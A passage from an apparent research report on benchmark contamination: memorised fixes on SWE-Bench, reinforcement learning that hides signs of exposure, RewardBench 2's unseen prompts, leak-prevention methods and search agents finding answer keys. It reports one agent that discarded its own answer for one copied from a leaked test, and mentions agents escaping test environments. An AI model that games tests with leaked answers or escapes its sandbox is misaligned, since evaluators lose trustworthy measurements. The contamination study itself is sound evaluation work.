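OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the task's description, official fix and tests, and could change its approach after each reply. One judge model rated how much new information the replies contained, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models under test reproduced the official fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI published examples but no count of tasks per model, so the extent of the contamination is unclear.

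The two problems reinforce each other. A model that has memorized the official fix can pass a test that unfairly requires a particular function name, while a model that writes an equally good solution with a different name fails. The 31 nearly impossible tasks are worth 6.2 points, although a model might have passed some of them through lucky guesses.

Much of this exposure came from the public software projects that supplied the benchmark's tasks. The tasks are old bugs, and their fixes were online before anyone chose the bugs for a test, so keeping the task list secret would not have prevented it.

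The models recalled less of SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, and none reproduced a complete fix word for word. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation because the benchmark contained broken tasks, not because of contamination.

### How later training hides the signs

Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can weaken the signs of exposure while preserving much of the advantage. They took the model they had fine-tuned on test questions and trained it further, on questions from outside the tests, with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO has the model write several answers to each question and makes the better ones more probable.

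LiRA's AUROC fell from 89% to 80%. After 156 steps, Min-K% and similar probes did little better than guessing. Developers of reasoning models often train for much longer than that, so they could unintentionally hide contamination.

After reinforcement learning, the exposed model averaged 45.6% on the six tests, while a clean model with the same training scored 40.5%. The exposed model's advantage had fallen from 8.8 points to about 5, so more than half of it remained even as the signs of exposure faded. Wang and colleagues put the remaining advantage at 7.1 points, but they compared the exposed model with a clean model that had no reinforcement learning.

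Four further rounds of ordinary fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the exposure, so the cause was not simply more training. Wang and colleagues traced it to clipping, a rule that stops an update from changing a token's probability too much. If the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one moves too far from 1, that token no longer contributes to the update. They switched clipping on and off and measured the AUROC of the simple loss probe:

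| Training after exposure | With clipping | Without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.3% | 73.3% |
| RAFT++ | 57.6% | 74.4% |
| RAFT | n/a | 77.5% |
| None | n/a | 75.5% |

RAFT fine-tunes the model on its own correct answers, and RAFT++ adds clipping and a related weighting. The probe stopped working well only when clipping was on.

To explain this, Wang and colleagues compare the model's average loss on its correct answers to exposed and unexposed questions. Before reinforcement learning, the gap is wide because the model is more confident about questions it has seen. Its correct answers to unexposed questions include more improbable ones, and clipping reduces their influence. The updates then mostly reinforce its typical correct answers, so its loss falls faster on unexposed questions than on exposed ones and the gap narrows. The derivation assumes, among other simplifications, that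 the reinforcement learning uses the test questions themselves, so the experiment is the better evidence.

Exposure at the end of training can be just as hard to detect. Wang and colleagues took models that could already reason well and fine-tuned them on half of each test's questions, with worked answers. One model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, but nearly all the probes did little better than guessing. The model had also become more confident about the unexposed half of each test. A probe that relies on a difference between exposed and unexposed items will fail whenever exposure to some items helps with all of them, as it did on MuSR.

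### Audits that need only text

The method in *Uncovering the Tells* works without token probabilities. It has a model predict a word in a document twice, once from the preceding text alone and once with excerpts from similar documents added before that text. The excerpts usually improve predictions in an unfamiliar document but tend to worsen them in a memorised one. In one patent that a model had trained on, the excerpts corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11, while in a newer patent they corrected 10 and spoiled 1.

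Only about a tenth of predictions change, so the method saves requests by testing words that also occur in the added excerpts. With 16 words from each of 100 documents, an audit takes 3,200 requests. On the 11 base models, the method separated exposed from unexposed datasets with an AUROC of 95%, compared with 73% for a probe that asked the models to continue a document word for word.

These results may somewhat overstate how well exposure can be detected. The unexposed datasets were newer than the models, so they may also have differed from the exposed ones in style or subject. The exposed datasets were large collections, such as patents and program code, rather than benchmarks with a few hundred items. Lau and colleagues describe their audits of commercial models as mainly exploratory.

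Lau and colleagues also found that most of the signal remained after later training with fine-tuning or direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a chat model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Neither uses the clipping that hid the signs in Wang and colleagues' study, so the two results may not conflict. Nobody can yet rely on Lau and colleagues' detection method to find benchmark exposure in a model that has had extensive reinforcement learning.

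### Reward models

Reward models output a score instead of text, so they cannot complete a half-shown item or continue a list of questions, and they give no token probabilities for Min-K% or the order test. If a reward model started from an open chat model, an evaluator could probe that chat model instead, which might reveal exposure from earlier stages but not from the reward model's own preference training. Judge models do write text, so researchers can probe them in the usual ways.

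For that stage, the closest equivalent of a text's loss is the penalty on the test's preference label. Training on the test's labels should lower this penalty by widening the gap between the two completions' rewards. But the gap is also wide for easy pairs, so the evaluator would need to compare it with the gap from a reward model that had the same starting point but was trained without matching prompts.

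A probe that takes less work would be to reword the test prompts and keep the completions the same. If the gaps shrank more than they did for newly written prompts, the reward model might have memorised the original wording. This test would probably miss a reward model that had learned from new completions to the same prompts, because that knowledge could carry over to the reworded versions. Exposure to the prompts alone would be even harder to detect, because it may not change the gap at all.

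The order test relies on an arbitrary choice, and an evaluator building a new test could do the same. They could include pairs of equally good completions and toss a coin to decide which one to label as chosen. An unexposed reward model should agree with about half of these labels. With 100 pairs, it would agree with 60 or more only about 3% of the time. Much higher agreement would be strong evidence that the labels had leaked, but the method could not detect reuse of the prompts alone.

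## Building a reward-model test from unseen prompts

A finished reward model shows few signs of what it was trained on, so testing it with prompts that are unlikely to be in its training data is easier than looking for traces of exposure afterwards. RewardBench 2 takes this approach, and most of its prompts are previously unpublished messages that people had typed to a chatbot. Malik and colleagues, most of them at Ai2, released it in June 2025 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

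### From chat logs to test items

The messages come from WildChat, a project that offered people free use of ChatGPT in return for permission to record their conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, published a million of these conversations, and the recording continued. Malik and colleagues took prompts from the part that the project had not released and built the benchmark in four stages:

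1. Select prompts. One model rated the quality of the prompts, a classifier sorted them by topic, and the researchers inspected the results.
2. Search for overlap. Using the Tülu 3 toolkit, the researchers compared the prompts with twenty widely used downstream evaluations and made sure that none overlapped.
3. Collect completions. Twenty models wrote nearly all of them, and people wrote a few.
4. Check the items. Manual checks and further filters cut about 3,000 prompts to 1,865.

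Most items have one correct completion and three wrong ones. A reward model earns the point only if it gives the correct completion the highest reward, so guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% on RewardBench. The six domains are:

| Domain | Items | Source of prompts | What makes a completion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Unreleased user prompts | It contains factual errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Unreleased user prompts with an added constraint | It breaks the constraint, such as "Answer without the letter u" |
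| Math | 183 | Unreleased user prompts | Its answer is wrong |
| Safety | 450 | CoCoNot | It complies with a request that it should decline |
| Focus | 495 | Unreleased user prompts | It answers a slightly different question |
| Ties | 102 | Written by the researchers with help from AI models | It is not among the several correct answers |

The four domains built on user prompts contain 1,313 items, or 70% of the benchmark. They determine two thirds of the final score because that score is the unweighted average of the six domains. The safety prompts, however, derive from CoCoNot, a 2024 dataset about requests that chatbots should decline, so developers could have trained on the originals.

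Ties has its own scoring rule. One of its prompts is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers. Suppose a reward model gives 5.0 to "red", 4.6 to "green", 4.2 to "violet" and 3.8 to "brown". It gets part of the credit for scoring every correct answer above the wrong one. It loses the rest because the gap between violet and brown (0.4) is smaller than the gap between red and violet (0.8), which means its scores depend more on which correct answer is given than on whether the answer is correct.

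### Deciding which completion is correct

Unpublished prompts have no published answers, so Malik and colleagues had to establish the correct completions themselves. For factuality, they had models answer some prompts normally and others with an instruction to include subtle errors. GPT-4o labeled each answer accurate or inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four, and the researchers dropped the roughly 30% of items on which it and GPT-4o disagreed.

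For the math items, the researchers provisionally treated the most common answer among several models as correct, and they checked every item by hand. They used programs to check the constraints in the instruction-following items. All four completions to each of these prompts come from the same model, so that the correct one is not simply better written. For the Focus items, a model altered each prompt slightly, and answers to the altered prompts served as the wrong completions. For example, one user asked about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and a wrong completion describes the environmental effects.

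Even when a test uses unseen prompts, training can still prepare a reward model for the completions. Malik and colleagues compared how reward models ranked eight chat models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models tended to rank answers from the model they were built on higher than other reward models did. The benchmark mixes completions from many models to limit this advantage.

Training data and a test can also be connected if the same judge model labels both. GPT-4o labelled the Tülu preference data, about 270,000 pairs, and helped label the factuality items. Malik and colleagues trained versions of one reward model on different data. The best version trained on Tülu data scored 74.3% on Factuality, and the best trained on Skywork data scored 62.9%. Preference leakage may account for some of this difference. However, the Tülu data is more than three times as large as the Skywork data, and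 Claude's check should have removed items that reflected only GPT-4o's preferences.

On Focus, the order was reversed, with 71.3% for Tülu data and 93.7% for Skywork data. The Skywork data includes 8,504 pairs from the OffsetBias dataset. According to Liu and colleagues at Skywork, the rejected completions in that dataset look well formed but contain specific errors. Training on such pairs may have prepared the reward model for Focus without exposing it to any test prompts. How useful that skill is depends on whether the same errors occur in real use.

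### Where other benchmarks get their prompts

Three other reward-model tests from 2024 differ in their choice of prompts. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reuses prompts from older tests but makes the completions harder to tell apart. In most domains, GPT-4o writes both completions, and the rejected one may differ from the other by a single wrong word. Each completion comes in a short version, a detailed version and a detailed version with formatting. The test can therefore show whether a reward model scores a well-presented wrong answer above a plain correct one.

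*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two parts. One contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena with their prompts and completions. The other contains prompts from five public benchmarks, with 32 completions per prompt, all sampled from one model, that are checked automatically for correctness.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses more than 3,000 user prompts, mainly from the public part of WildChat. These prompts are as realistic as those in RewardBench 2, but developers could train on them. For example, *WildChat-50M* (Feuer and Hegde, 2025) added responses from more than 50 models to the public conversations for research on post-training.

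| Benchmark | Source of prompts | Completions compared | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Mostly earlier tests | 2 | Existing ratings and labels, with human checks |
| RM-Bench | AlpacaEval, HumanEvalPack, MATH, XSTest and other safety sets | 2 | Automatic and human checks |
| PPE, correctness | MMLU-Pro, MATH, GPQA, MBPP Plus, IFEval | Up to 32 | Automatic checks |
| PPE, human preference | Chatbot Arena | 2 | Visitors' votes |
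| RMB | Mostly public WildChat | 2, or one winner and at least two losers | Ratings by GPT-4 |
| RewardBench 2 | Mostly unreleased WildChat | 4 for most items | Depends on the domain |

Malik and colleagues count only RewardBench 2 and the human-preference part of PPE as having unseen prompts. Those PPE prompts are less private than "unseen" suggests, because they come from Chatbot Arena, where users had already sent each one to two chat models. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is "a very real possibility" and say they can replace the Arena votes with newer ones at any time.

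Most of RewardBench 2's labels are based on correctness instead of taste, which is an advantage over the Arena votes. RMB's labels are less certain. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to compare a sample of the completions, the human raters agreed with GPT-4 on 75% of the helpfulness pairs and 78% of the harmlessness pairs.

### Why scores fell by about 20 points

Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. The two tests differ in several ways besides prompt familiarity, so the drop alone doesn't show that familiar prompts had inflated the old scores.

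One is the number of completions. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, the model that led RewardBench in October 2024, scored 93.8% on the old test and 75.8% on the new one. On RewardBench it had to prefer the correct completion to one wrong one, and on RewardBench 2 it usually has to prefer it to three. If it won each comparison independently with a probability of 93.8%, it would win all three with a probability of

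0.938³ = 0.825

The format alone would then account for 11 of the 18 points. *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025) lists Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model at 92.5% on RewardBench. The same calculation predicts a score of 79.1% for that model. Its actual score is 73.1%, so the format would account for 13 of the 19 points.

The comparisons are not independent, because a reward model that underrates the correct completion may rank it below all three wrong ones. The format would not lower the 27-billion-parameter model's score if its errors always coincided, but would lower it to 81.4% if they never did, because the model would then fail 3 × 6.2% of the items. The format can therefore account for between 0 and 12.4 points of the fall, provided that the new comparisons are as hard as the old ones. At least 5.6 points must have another cause, such as harder comparisons.

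RMB offers more direct evidence, because it draws both formats from the same pool of prompts and completions:

| Reward model or judge | Helpfulness, pairs | Helpfulness, lists | Harmlessness, pairs | Harmlessness, lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 63.9% | 81.4% | 68.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 65.3% | 47.2% | 72.1% | 56.1% |

A model passes a list only if it ranks the winner above every loser. The longer format lowered these scores by 13 to 18 points, even though the prompts came from the same sources.

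The subject matter changed too. Malik and colleagues designed Focus, Safety and Math as improved versions of material in older tests, while the other three domains test new skills. The scores of the 27-billion-parameter model can be set side by side:

| RewardBench section | Score | RewardBench 2 domain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat Hard | 91.4% | Focus | 93.2% |
| Safety | 92.0% | Safety | 94.2% |
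| Reasoning (math and code) | 96.1% | Math | 70.5% |
| None | | Factuality | 73.7% |
| None | | Precise instruction following | 40.3% |
| None | | Ties | 82.6% |

On Focus and Safety, the model did slightly better than on the corresponding old sections, even though it had to score the correct completion above three wrong ones. The old and new sections are not matched in difficulty, so this does not rule out an exposure effect on the old test. But the overall fall comes entirely from the other domains. If the precise instruction following domain were excluded, the model would average 82.8%.

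Harder completions can lower scores by just as much when the prompts stay the same. RM-Bench draws on the same pool of prompts as RewardBench and also compares two completions at a time, but Skywork's smaller model scored 70.1% on it, 22 points below its RewardBench score. On the correctness pairs in PPE, whose prompts come from well-known public benchmarks, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 56%, where guessing would score 50%.

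Skywork's original and cleaned training data allow a narrower comparison. The 27-billion-parameter model scored 75.8% on RewardBench 2 when trained on the original data and 75.3% when trained on the cleaned data, from which some of the RewardBench matches had been removed. If the matches had inflated the first version's RewardBench score, that version should have lost more points on the new test than the second. It lost slightly fewer, 18.0 against 19.0. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and many matched prompts remained in the cleaned data, so a modest exposure effect is still possible.

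The best sign of inflated scores on the first RewardBench is that they track RewardBench 2 scores less closely for other developers' models than for the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves, where the correlation was 0.97. The researchers see this gap as possible "metric capture", meaning that developers had fitted their models to the first RewardBench. This is plausible, since Skywork and others used RewardBench to judge their training methods. But the 17 models include a few very bad ones, which raises their correlation, and other developers' models also vary more in design. Even if metric capture is real, it may have come from repeated tuning on the scores rather than exposure to the prompts.

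### Scores since the release

Malik and colleagues report a top score of 84.1%, for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The model scored lowest on precise instruction following, at 66.3%. Another model has probably beaten that overall score since. Wizwand's *reward modeling*, a web page of benchmark results, lists a top score of 92.1%, though without a model name.

Scores have risen faster on RM-Bench, which uses recycled prompts, than on RewardBench 2. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) gives RM-Bench scores of 67.6% for the cleaned version of Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model and 92.8% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a gain of 25 points. On RewardBench 2, the same two models are 9 points apart. A version of the newer model trained on 40 million preference pairs reached 96.0% on RM-Bench.

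The details of this pattern suggest a cause other than exposure to old prompts, although such exposure could also produce it. The largest gain, from 42.1% to 86.5%, was on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong completion has the more attractive style. On the easy comparisons, where the correct completion has the better style, the gain was 8 points. The newer model has evidently learned to give less weight to length and formatting, which helps more on RM-Bench than on RewardBench 2.

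Not all newer reward-model tests prioritise unseen prompts. The stated design aims of *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, which covers images as well as text, are challenging prompts, responses from the latest models and strong agreement among experts. It has 1,000 expert-labelled pairs for each of four tasks. Leading judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 66% to 75% on it, and people score above 90%.

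### Choosing completions with a reward model

Malik and colleagues first used best-of-N sampling to test whether RewardBench 2 identifies useful reward models. Tülu 3 8B SFT, a chat model whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning, wrote 16 completions for each prompt from seven downstream tests. Each of 113 reward models then selected the completion it rated highest for each prompt, and the researchers scored the selections. These scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores.

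They chose this chat model because stronger ones answered so many questions correctly that it hardly mattered which of the 16 completions was picked. The correlation may therefore be lower for a chat model that is already good at the task.

It also depends on the range of reward models. Individual best-of-16 results are available for the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues later used in reinforcement learning. Three of these are deliberately bad, because the researchers reversed the labels in their training data. Across all 17, the correlation with RewardBench 2 is 0.92. Without those three, it falls to about 0.65. The same 14 reward models also took the other tests:

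| Reward-model test | Prompts shared with the seven downstream tests | Correlation with best-of-16 results |
|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preference | None known | 0.88 |
| PPE, correctness | From MATH and IFEval | 0.85 |
| RM-Bench | From AlpacaEval, MATH and HumanEval | 0.81 |
| RewardBench 2 | None found | 0.65 |
| RewardBench | From AlpacaEval, MATH and HumanEval | 0.43 |

Shared prompts can raise such a correlation without making a test more informative, and they may have done so for RM-Bench and the correctness part of PPE. But the table doesn't show this pattern consistently, since the test with the highest correlation has no known shared prompts and the one with the lowest has many. With only 14 reward models, several of them near copies of each other, most of these differences could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the RewardBench 2 correlation runs from about 0.2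 to 0.9.

A reward model can score higher on unseen prompts and still be the wrong choice. Malik and colleagues trained one reward model on Tülu data and another on Skywork data, with the same starting model and settings. The Skywork version scored higher on RewardBench (87.1% against 78.8%) and on RewardBench 2 (65.8% against 60.0%). But when each model chose among 16 completions on seven downstream tests, the Skywork version's choices scored 49.2%, compared with 53.6% for the Tülu version's. Skywork data mainly helps with Focus and Safety, which the downstream tests measure little, so someone who needs those skills might still be right to prefer the Skywork version.

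### Reinforcement learning and model lineage

The link to reinforcement learning is weaker. Malik and colleagues used the 17 reward models to train Tülu 3 8B SFT by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning. Before this training, the chat model averaged 54.1% on nine downstream tests. Afterwards the averages were:

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 scores | Chat model's average after PPO |
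|---|---|---|
| 9 built on Tülu models, with Tülu data in their training | 49.8–68.7% | 59.5–60.7% |
| 2 built on a Tülu model, with Skywork data only | 65.6–66.7% | 57.0–58.5% |
| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9% | 54.5–56.4% |
| 3 trained on reversed labels | 6.1–42.0% | 38.0–56.4% |

RewardBench 2 identified the very bad reward models, but among the nine in the first row, a gap of 19 points on the benchmark made almost no difference to the result. The highest-scoring reward model overall improved the chat model by only 0.4 points.

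Malik and colleagues attribute this to lineage, the series of models from which a reward model descends. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tülu models share a base model and differ only in their later training, but that difference was apparently enough to make the rewards less useful. Changing the penalty that keeps the chat model close to its starting point did not close the gap. The evidence on lineage comes from only three reward models, and the experiment does not show why lineage matters.

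The practical advice is to use a high-scoring reward model's recipe to train a model from the chat model's own family. Nathan Lambert told VentureBeat that companies can instead use the benchmark to pick a finished reward model when they are filtering data or choosing among completions.

Frick and colleagues found a similar problem with RewardBench. They used nine reward models to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by direct preference optimisation, then had Chatbot Arena's visitors compare the results in 12,190 votes. The version trained with Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, then the leader on RewardBench, was rated 1173, compared with 1178 for the original Llama model. Across the nine, higher RewardBench scores went with slightly worse chat models, while PPE scores correlated with the ratings at 0.77.

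PPE may have succeeded partly because its votes, most of the prompts in the training experiment and the final evaluation all came from Chatbot Arena. Frick and colleagues kept the MATH and MMLU-Pro training prompts separate from the test but don't mention doing so for the 7,000 Arena prompts.

RM-Bench has a clearer overlap with its downstream tests. Liu, Yao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and PPO results, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. However, the 0.55 correlation is based on only four reward models, and the downstream tests included XSTest and HumanEval+, whose prompts also appear in RM-Bench.

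RewardBench 2 avoids that overlap, but its downstream tests are old and public. GSM8K and MATH date from 2021, and the base models used to build reward models may have trained on their answers. In that case, a reward model would choose well among completions to a GSM8K problem because it had memorized the answer, and the new prompts in RewardBench 2 would not reveal this.

No experiment has isolated the benefit of unseen prompts in a reward-model test. Such an experiment would need two sets of prompts, one old and one new, matched in subject and difficulty. The same chat models would write completions to both, and the same procedure would label them. Researchers would then test reward models trained with and without the old prompts. If the models trained with the old prompts had a larger advantage on the old set than on the new one, the difference would measure the score inflation that unseen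 prompts prevent.

A study that starts from existing results would take less work. A Stanford collection holds item-level responses from 188 models to Malik and colleagues' benchmark. Researchers could search public preference data for close matches to each item and check whether the models trained on that data do better on the matched items.

### How unseen the prompts are

Malik and colleagues checked their prompts against twenty evaluations, which supports the claim that RewardBench 2 is independent of common downstream tests. They do not report a similar search of preference datasets or pretraining data, so the claim that the prompts are unseen depends largely on WildChat not having released the conversations.

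However, OpenAI received the prompts before the benchmark existed, because WildChat's users typed them into a service that ran on OpenAI's models. Users may also have asked other chatbots the same questions, and the developers of those chatbots could have logged the questions and trained on them.

Many prompts are ordinary questions. One factuality item asks for "the basic differences between TEST Cricket and One-Day Cricket", which websites have surely explained many times. A reward model built on a language model trained on those explanations will find factual errors more easily. The item is supposed to test this general knowledge, but a preference dataset could also contain almost the same question with labelled completions.

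WildChat itself may contain near-duplicates. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, found large spikes of apparently non-conversational activity in the later part of the data. If the same person or program sent similar prompts over a long period, some may be in the public part and others in the part used to build the benchmark. The quality filters probably removed much of this material, but nobody has reported how many near-duplicates remain.

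Publishing RewardBench 2 weakened whatever protection its prompts had at first. The public dataset includes the chosen and rejected completions with the prompts, so a developer who trains on it by mistake exposes the reward model to the labels as well. The prompts may also have become public through WildChat. The version that *Adopt ≠ Adapt* analyses includes conversations up to 31 July 2025, almost two months after the benchmark came out, and may contain some of the conversations from which the prompts were taken.

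*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes this as a general weakness of fixed tests, because unpublished problems reduce contamination at release but may later enter training data. For example, the first RewardBench's leaderboard on Hugging Face no longer accepts new results and carries a warning that many of the top models trained on contaminated data.

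## Keeping prompts unseen after a test is released

Once evaluators publish a test, as happened with RewardBench 2, anyone can copy its prompts into training data. Evaluators have several ways to prevent or delay this:

| Method | How it works | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private test set | The evaluator never publishes the prompts | Outsiders cannot check the items | Prompts still go to the models under test |
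| Regular replacement | The evaluator keeps adding new prompts and retiring old ones | Constant writing and labelling | New prompts can leak as soon as they appear |
| Templates | A program fills in names, numbers or topics | Designing the template and obtaining the answers | Models can learn the template |
| Encrypted or gated file | Readers need a password or permission | Very little | Anyone with access can post a readable copy |
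| Canary string | A unique marker lets developers find the file and remove it | Almost nothing | Copies often lack the marker |

### Private, replaced and generated prompts

A private test set gives the best protection against copying, because a web crawl cannot collect prompts that nobody has posted. But the evaluator has to run every test or persuade developers to submit their models, as NIST does.

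LiveBench, a general test of language models, and LiveCodeBench instead publish new questions regularly, so that the latest ones are newer than most models' training data. The LiveBench paper's title included "contamination-free" in 2024, but this was changed to "contamination-limited" by the time the paper appeared at ICLR in 2025. The later term is more accurate, because models can be trained on a question once it is published.

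Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LASTINGBENCH*, call constant replacement costly and unsustainable, though they were proposing an alternative. The cost is probably higher for preference benchmarks, because each new prompt also needs new completions and a label. Small updates also give imprecise scores. If an update adds 170 items, a score of 75% on those items has a margin of error of 6.5 points. Evaluators may therefore have to pool several updates, and the older items will have had time to leak.

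Replacing prompts also helps when a test has not leaked but models have already learned the facts behind it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) introduced a test for agents that search the web. According to The Decoder, its developers ran eleven models without search tools and concluded that search agents rely heavily on what they learned in training. Questions about a fixed set of facts become easier with each generation of models, so LiveBrowseComp uses questions tied to a particular time and keeps refreshing them.

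Templates reduce the work of writing new prompts. With 20 listeners and 50 facts, "Explain to [listener] why [fact]" gives 1,000 prompts, including ones about why seawater is salty. For arithmetic, a program can also calculate the answers, so new items take almost no work. A template for a preference benchmark would save only the work of writing prompts, because no program can reliably decide which of two such explanations is better.

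Angulo and colleagues recommend publishing the procedure that generates the items, so that anyone can produce a fresh set after the old one leaks. But a developer can use the same procedure to produce as many practice items as it wants. A high score would then show that the model can handle the template, which may be a much narrower skill than the evaluator meant to test.

### Encrypted files and canary strings

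In 2023, Alon Jacovi and colleagues advised evaluators to encrypt published test files and forbid people to redistribute them in readable form. The password can be public, because the encryption only has to stop web crawlers. Gating a file also blocks crawlers, by requiring readers to register or accept terms first.

A canary string is a long random code that the evaluator places in a test file, with a request not to train on any document that contains it. A developer can search for the code and drop those documents, with almost no risk of false matches. If a model can reproduce the code, it was almost certainly trained on a document that contained it.

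A canary string marks a whole document, but contamination often happens one prompt at a time. Someone who copies the sea-salt prompt into an instruction dataset will probably leave the string behind. Canary strings therefore offer little protection to preference benchmarks, whose prompts often circulate as separate rows in other datasets. They also work only if developers choose to filter out documents that contain them.

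There is little direct evidence of how much encryption or canary strings reduce exposure. Gating has failed in at least one documented case. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) found that other Hugging Face users had posted ungated copies, including the answers, of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions.

### Prompts sent to a model's developer

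To test a closed model, an evaluator has to send every prompt to the company that runs it. In 2024, Simone Balloccu and colleagues estimated that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by testing closed models through web interfaces (cited in Angulo et al.). The companies may or may not have trained on these samples.

Building a preference benchmark exposes its prompts before the first test, because evaluators send them to chat models to collect completions. If a commercial judge model then labels the pairs of completions, its developer receives the prompt, both completions and the verdict, which make up a complete test item.

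Evaluators can avoid sending prompts to an outside company by running open-weight models on their own computers. With closed models, they can ask for a contract that forbids the company from keeping the prompts, but they cannot easily check that the company complies.

### Answers found online during a test

An agent with web access may find a test's answers while taking the test. Han and colleagues call this search-time contamination. They ran three of Perplexity's search agents on HLE and two other tests, and counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a copy of it from Hugging Face. The rates were about 3.4% on HLE, 1% on SimpleQA (short factual questions) and 2% to 4% on GPQA. In one case, the agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in a copy of HLE, and gave the one it had found.

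A higher score on these questions could mean that they were easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, copies on Hugging Face raised the overall HLE score by about half a point (3.4% of 15), although that could matter when comparing closely ranked models.

An agent blocked from one website can still search others. When the researchers limited the search to pages from before each test's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA also fell. Scores may have fallen because the agent lost access to copies of the tests on other sites, but the limit also removed newer pages that it could legitimately have used.

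Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for answers on any website. They ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent, on six sets of medical questions and had a judge model check whether each retrieved page revealed the answer:

| Test | Questions | Agent retrieved the answer | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
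| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| HLE, medical subset | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

Most of the gain from searching does not seem to come from leaked answers. On MedXpertQA, accuracy rose by 12 points even though the agent found leaked answers to fewer than 1% of the questions. On MedMCQA, where leaks were most common, leaving out the affected questions lowers the score from 87.3% to about 85%.

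Wang and colleagues put the score inflation on HLE at up to 4%, which matches the difference between the agent's score on all questions (24.8%) and its score on questions where the search returned no link to a dataset host or exam site (20.8%). But they also show that such a link often does not help the agent. It retrieved the answers to only three of the 149 HLE questions, so the detected leaks cannot have added more than 2 points.

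A leak may also fail to raise a model's score because the model can already answer the question. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without. Another agent, Valyu, visited no such pages for MedQA, perhaps because it searches curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research. Its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

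Researchers can check an agent's logs for signs of copying after a test. *Agent2World* (2025) compared everything its search agent had retrieved with the reference solutions to 50 programming tasks and found no shared sequence of ten tokens. This makes copying unlikely, though the comparison could miss a copied solution whose variables had been renamed.

Before running an agent, evaluators can also estimate the risk by searching the web for the test questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports such a search for 513 MMLU questions. The correct answer appeared in the results for 25.3% of them, but a short answer can easily appear on an unrelated page. For 13.8%, the results also contained more than 30% of the question's 8-grams, which is better evidence of a leak.

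The safest setup gives every agent the same offline collection of documents, with copies of the test removed. Even this can fail, because a capable agent may break out of its test environment.

### How CursorBench leaked

A private test can also leak from inside the company that owns it. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, has an internal test of coding agents called CursorBench. According to Epoch AI, its tasks come from real sessions in Cursor's editor and include finding bugs and answering questions about a codebase.

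Cursor trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI. According to a footnote in Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase accidentally entered the training data and gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, though the exact impact is unclear. Cursor left the CursorBench score out of the announcement, removed the codebase from the training data for future models and began a larger update of the test.

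The footnote mentions the codebase, not the test's prompts or solutions. A model that has trained on a codebase can navigate it more easily, and a later snapshot may contain the fix for a bug that a task describes. Grok 4.5 also trained on trillions of tokens of data from Cursor's users. The test's tasks come from Cursor users' sessions too, but Cursor does not say whether any of those sessions were in the training data.

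### Five types of contamination

Angulo and colleagues divide contamination into five types according to what reaches the model and when:

| Type | What reaches the model | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item | A web crawl collects a forum thread that quotes the question | Keep the item private, or remove it from training data |
| Derivative | The material behind the item | A model trains on the codebase that a coding task is about | Track sources, and write items that combine several of them |
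| Temporal | The outcome the item asks about | A model asked to predict which gene causes a disease has trained on papers announcing the discovery | Ask about questions that were still open when training ended |
| Distributional | The pattern that the items follow | A new arithmetic problem uses a familiar template | Change names and numbers and compare the scores |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test | An agent finds the answer key on Hugging Face | Isolate the agent and read its logs |

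They argue that a private test set stops only direct contamination. This is right for derivative and temporal contamination, because hiding a question does not hide a published case report or a discovery that was in the news.

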